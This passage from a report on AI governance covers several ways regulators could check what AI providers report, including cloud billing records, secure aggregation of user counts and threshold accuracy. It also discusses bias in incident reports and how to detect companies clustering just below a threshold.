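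A second source that the AI company doesn't control is the records cloud companies already collect for billing, fraud detection and running their services (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Suppose the AI company running the public service with 100 million users rents its 3,500 H100s from a cloud company, which bills it for 84,000 chip-hours a day. If the AI company reports 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day, its chips ran at a third of their rated speed, which is plausible. If it reports a tenth of that, they ran at about 3%, and an auditor should ask why it is paying for so many chips it barely uses.

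The check fails if the provider owns its chips or spreads its work over several cloud companies, because nobody adds up the records. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which each cloud company would track a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. This would work within a single cloud company, but a customer using five could stay below the warning level at each.

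Working out what the chips were doing is harder. Software trained on records of power, network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. No published study gives a false-alarm rate for detection based on power use alone. An H100 can already count its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, so they offer little protection against tampering by the chip's owner. Tamper-resistant counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chip makers began now, regulators could start relying on them between about 2032 and 2034.

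Checking invoices is cheaper. A provider that under-reports its tokens to a regulator still has to charge customers for them, so an auditor could ask fifty customers for their bills and compare them with the provider's accounts. Free products and internal agents don't generate invoices, so the regulator has to rely on the provider's logs for those.

### Components without proof

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy lists 20 mechanisms for governing AI while it is in use. Six record what a system does, seven help show whether a record or claim can be trusted, and seven restrict the system. For 15 of the 20, at least one major provider has the commercial components in production. Two more could be ready in two or three years, and two need perhaps five to ten years of research. The last, which would meter the energy and cost of each request, is speculative.

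Fifteen out of 20 sounds close to a working system of supervision, but the rating only means that the components exist. Logs of the documents a model consulted count as deployable even though they are not tamper-evident. Of the five mechanisms that are not ready, three would supply proof:

- A sealed area of a chip could sign a statement of which model ran inside it. Google and Amazon sell sealed computing, but none of the four companies offers it through its ordinary model service.
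- A zero-knowledge proof could show mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model or the question. Producing one for a frontier model takes far too much computation.
- A certificate attached to each answer could tie it to the model, the input and the hardware.

The first looks like the best target for regulation. Ansari attributes its absence to companies' product decisions rather than to a lack of technology, and a legal requirement could change those decisions.

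None of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. They are better suited to supervising companies than to policing a treaty between rivals.

The taxonomy is a single-author preprint, and its ratings are based mainly on what vendors' documents describe. Ansari checked that each feature appeared in the document cited for it but did not read the documents in full, and one of them, an Amazon guide, has about 4,800 pages. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. One changed rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13. A few changed ratings might alter the count of 15 components but would not change the finding that many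 exist.

### Adding up figures without revealing them

Companies may refuse to share user numbers because competitors or hackers could get them from the regulator's files. A cryptographic method called secure aggregation lets a regulator learn a total without learning any company's part of it. The three providers from the earlier user count can illustrate this, with A having 2,740,000 users, B 20,000 and C 1,050,000.

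1. Each pair of providers privately agrees on a random number below 10 million. A and B draw 6,318,402, A and C draw 1,905,777, and B and C draw 8,450,316.
2. In each pair, one provider adds the number to its user count and the other subtracts it.
3. Each provider keeps only the last seven digits of its result. If the result is negative, it first adds 10 million.
4. Each provider sends its result to the regulator, which adds them up and again keeps the last seven digits.

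| Provider | True count | Random numbers | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,740,000 | + 6,318,402 + 1,905,777 | 964,179 |
| B | 20,000 | − 6,318,402 + 8,450,316 | 2,151,914 |
| C | 1,050,000 | − 1,905,777 − 8,450,316 | 693,907 |
| Total | 3,810,000 | 0 | 3,810,000 |

Every random number appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the random numbers cancel and the regulator gets the correct total. The regulator can't learn anything about C's user count of 1,050,000 from the 693,907 that C sent, because with other random numbers C could have sent any number below 10 million. The method works as long as the true total is below 10 million. A regulator that expected more users would use more digits.

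The basic version breaks easily. If C forgets to report, the random numbers no longer cancel and the total is meaningless, so practical versions include a way to recover from a missing report. If A and B cooperate, they can subtract their own figures from a published total and find C's. If a fourth provider joins in May and the total rises by 200,000, everyone can guess the new provider's figure.

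The four steps also don't stop C from entering only half its users. To make audits possible, each provider could send a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint calculated from its true count and a secret random number. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the count, but C can't later produce a different count that matches it. Each month, auditors would choose a few providers at random and have them reveal the count behind the fingerprint and show how they calculated the number they sent. The auditors would then compare the count with the provider's logs. If auditors checked 10 of 300 providers a month and always recognised a false figure, a provider that lied every month would have a 33% chance of being caught within a year and a 70% chance within three.

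For a national regulator that can keep a file secure, a confidential spreadsheet is simpler than secure aggregation and shows which company to question. Secure aggregation is worth using when companies or governments don't trust whoever adds up the figures. It doesn't prevent double counting, because it adds counts without checking whether they include the same people.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists audits that others can verify and outside access to users' logs as unsolved problems, and recommends both to cryptographers. It also warns that many of the tools it describes are speculative, and that monitoring built for the largest developers could be used on individuals.

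### What a threshold catches

Suppose a regulator has accurate figures for 1,000 AI systems, 20 of which cause serious harm in a year. The regulator compares a high threshold with a lower one.

| | High threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Systems flagged | 50 | 200 |
| Harmful systems caught | 12 of 20 (60%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Harmful systems missed | 8 | 2 |
| Harmless systems flagged | 38 | 182 |
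| Share of flags that are correct | 24% | 9% |

Both thresholds identify harmful systems better than random selection, which would find an average of one among 50 systems and four among 200. But most of the companies that either threshold flags could correctly say that their system did no harm.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge the thresholds. The high threshold classifies 954 of the 1,000 systems correctly and the lower one 816, but a rule that never flagged anything would classify 980 correctly while missing all 20 systems that should be flagged.

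The choice of threshold depends on what the duties cost and how much harm they prevent. Suppose each flagged system needs an assessment that costs 100,000 euros and prevents the harm half the time. The lower threshold adds 150 assessments, at a total cost of 15 million euros, and catches six more harmful systems. It therefore prevents three more cases of harm, at 5 million euros each. That is worth paying to prevent the corruption of a set of hospital records, but not to prevent a few thousand wrong refunds. If the duties cost less, a lower threshold would be worthwhile more often.

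Twenty harmful systems are also too few to measure a threshold's catch rate precisely. If a threshold catches 12 of 20, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. Three years of data with 60 harmful systems would narrow that range to 47% to 71%, but by then companies would have replaced most of the systems. The regulator should avoid testing a threshold on the incidents used to choose it, because almost any set of past incidents has some cut-off that happens to fit. It could choose the threshold using one year's incidents and test it on the next year's.

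### Why incident reports mislead

The regulator in this example knows about all 20 harmful systems. In reality it would learn about most harm from incident reports, and a threshold changes who files them. Flagged companies have to look for incidents and disclose them, while customers of other companies may never find out that an AI system caused the problem.

Suppose 20 systems are harmful, 12 above the high threshold and eight below it. If the regulator learns about all 12 above the threshold but only two of the eight below it, its records will list 14 harmful systems, 12 of them flagged. The threshold will then seem to catch 86% of harmful systems when it actually catches 60%.

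Even a useless threshold can appear to work this way. Suppose a rule flags 200 of the 1,000 systems for a reason unrelated to harm, such as the first letter of the company's name. On average, it would flag four of the 20 harmful systems. If the regulator learned of all four but only four of the other 16, its records would show harm in 2% of flagged systems and 0.5% of the rest. Flagged systems would seem four times as likely to cause harm, and the regulator might conclude that its rule worked.

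When the duties prevent harm, they can cause the opposite error by making the threshold look less accurate than it is. If they prevent nine of the 12 harms above the high threshold, and everyone reports honestly, the records show three harmful systems above the threshold and eight below it. The threshold then appears to catch only 27% of harmful systems, and a legislature might repeal it even though it is working. Both errors can occur together, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

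One remedy is to investigate some unflagged systems as thoroughly as the flagged ones. This takes a big sample because harm is rare among unflagged systems. If the regulator picked 100 of the 950 systems below the high threshold, it would have about a 40% chance of finding none of the eight harmful ones. Researchers could also collect cases from insurers, courts and hospitals, whose records don't depend on whether a system was flagged. The cleanest comparison uses data from before any duties apply, when no company has been singled out.

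### A trial period

Röttger and colleagues recommend that reporting start several months before anyone fixes the thresholds, because any user threshold chosen now would be a guess. The regulator could then set the reporting threshold to cover, say, 90% of all users or the 100 largest providers.

During the same months, a regulator could compare definitions of a user by counting people who sent more than two, five or 20 requests a month and checking whether the ranking of models changed. If the ranking barely changed, the law could use the simplest definition. The study proposes a trial only for user numbers, but a regulator could add stored data, tool permissions and the time available for each human review, which also lack reliable public baselines.

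Several months would be enough to learn how large deployments are but not how harmful they are, because at the rate in the example, 1,000 systems would produce only about ten serious cases in half a year. The regulator would also need to audit the trial figures, because companies might underreport in the hope of getting a more convenient threshold later.

No regulator appears to have started such a trial for AI models. The twice-yearly user figures under the EU's Digital Services Act come closest, but they cover services, not models.

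Companies' voluntary disclosures can't replace a trial. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 kinds of information they might disclose. These include much of what a trial would collect, such as the amount of usage, its geographic spread, the monthly users of the developer's leading products, and major misuse and security incidents. Usage and impact after release were among the topics companies disclosed least about, along with training data and training compute.

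The average score on the index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may reflect new questions and newly included companies, but some companies also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, while IBM scored 95, so a company can clearly disclose this much if it wants to. For many of the least transparent topics, Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure. The index measures whether a company discloses a figure, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the company's figures are right.

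### Incidents per user, per task or per action

Reports of AI incidents are increasing, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). People are also using AI much more, so the increase alone doesn't show that AI is becoming more dangerous. If incidents doubled in a year while use grew tenfold, the number of incidents per use would have fallen by 80%. To calculate this rate, researchers need to measure how much people used the systems that had the incidents.

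The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Suppose a chatbot has 50 million users who each send 60 requests a month, and it causes 40 serious incidents a year. Another company sells agents to 3,000 business customers. Each customer runs ten agents, each agent makes 2,000 requests a day, and together the agents cause ten serious incidents a year.

| | Chatbot | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents a year | 40 | 10 |
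| Users | 50 million | 3,000 |
| Requests a year | 36 billion | 21.9 billion |
| Incidents per million users | 0.8 | 3,333 |
| Incidents per billion requests | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The agents look about 4,000 times as dangerous as the chatbot when measured per user, but less than half as dangerous when measured per request. The rate per user is the relevant one for a threshold based on users, because it shows how much harm to expect from a system with a given number of users. A threshold based on permission to act without review would need the rate of incidents per consequential action, so somebody would have to count those actions.

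Reporting systems in medicine and aviation offer some guidance on how to collect incidents. Ansari points out that medicines regulators run their own systems for reporting side effects, so drug makers don't decide what goes into them. In aviation, accident investigators are independent of both the airlines and the regulator, and reporting is separate from questions of blame. An AI company that expects a lawsuit after every report will report less, and the companies whose lawyers are best at avoiding reports will then appear to have the safest products. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend systems for reporting harm after release, and note that existing authorities may already have the power to deal with some of the problems these systems reveal.

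Because serious harm is rare, researchers could also count near misses, such as a wrong refund that an employee stops. These would accumulate much faster. But a shop with an alert employee would record more of them than a shop where nobody checks refunds, so researchers would first have to show that systems with more near misses also cause more harm.

This work has begun for incidents but not for usage, since companies publish so little about how their systems are used. California already requires reports of serious incidents, and New York will from January 2027. Reuel and colleagues still list evaluating AI's effects after release as an open problem.

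### Repeating the measurements

A threshold is fair only if different people who measure the same system get roughly the same result. To test this, a regulator could give three independent teams the same logs and legal definition, and have each calculate the compute, the number of users and the share of actions that a person reviewed. If the threshold were 5 million users and the teams counted 4.6, 5.1 and 5.3 million, the regulator could not tell from the definition whether the threshold applied. The regulator could then rewrite the definition and run the test again.

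How much disagreement is tolerable depends on how many products are near the threshold, which the trial period would show. If nearly all products are either ten times the threshold or a tenth of it, an error of 10% hardly matters.

Anthropic has studied how long its agents work alone, and OpenAI has counted human interventions, but neither measurement has been repeated. Outsiders would need the companies' internal records to do so. Neither study tested whether longer unsupervised work led to more harm.

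### Looking for companies just below the threshold

If a threshold is worth avoiding, some companies will stay just below it. Economists call this bunching and look for it in tax records, where people tend to report incomes just below the point at which a higher rate begins. Without a threshold, the number of companies should change smoothly with size, so a cluster just below the threshold and a gap just above it suggest that companies are adjusting their behaviour or their figures.

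Suppose the trial period showed about 12 products with 4.5 to 5 million users and 11 with 5 to 5.5 million. A year after duties take effect for products with at least 5 million users, there are 19 in the lower range and four in the upper range. About seven products seem to have stayed below the threshold because of the rule. With numbers this small, part of the shift could be chance, so the regulator should check whether it persists.

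Bunching has two possible causes, which call for different responses. A provider may have stopped accepting new users, in which case the threshold has limited its reach, though the people it turned away may be worse off. Or it may have changed how it counts users, for example by merging accounts. Other records can help distinguish the two. If a provider's reported users level off at 4.9 million while the tokens it bills for keep growing by 10% a month, an auditor should check the user count first, although existing users may be using the product more.

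The method needs a fairly large number of companies. It could not test a rule for the five to ten US developers at the frontier, but it could work for user or data thresholds that apply to hundreds of providers. No such study of AI deployments seems to exist yet, which is unsurprising because so few deployment thresholds are in force. Researchers could practise on the user figures that online platforms publish under the Digital Services Act. Among platforms that give an exact number, they could check whether unusually many report just under 45 million users.
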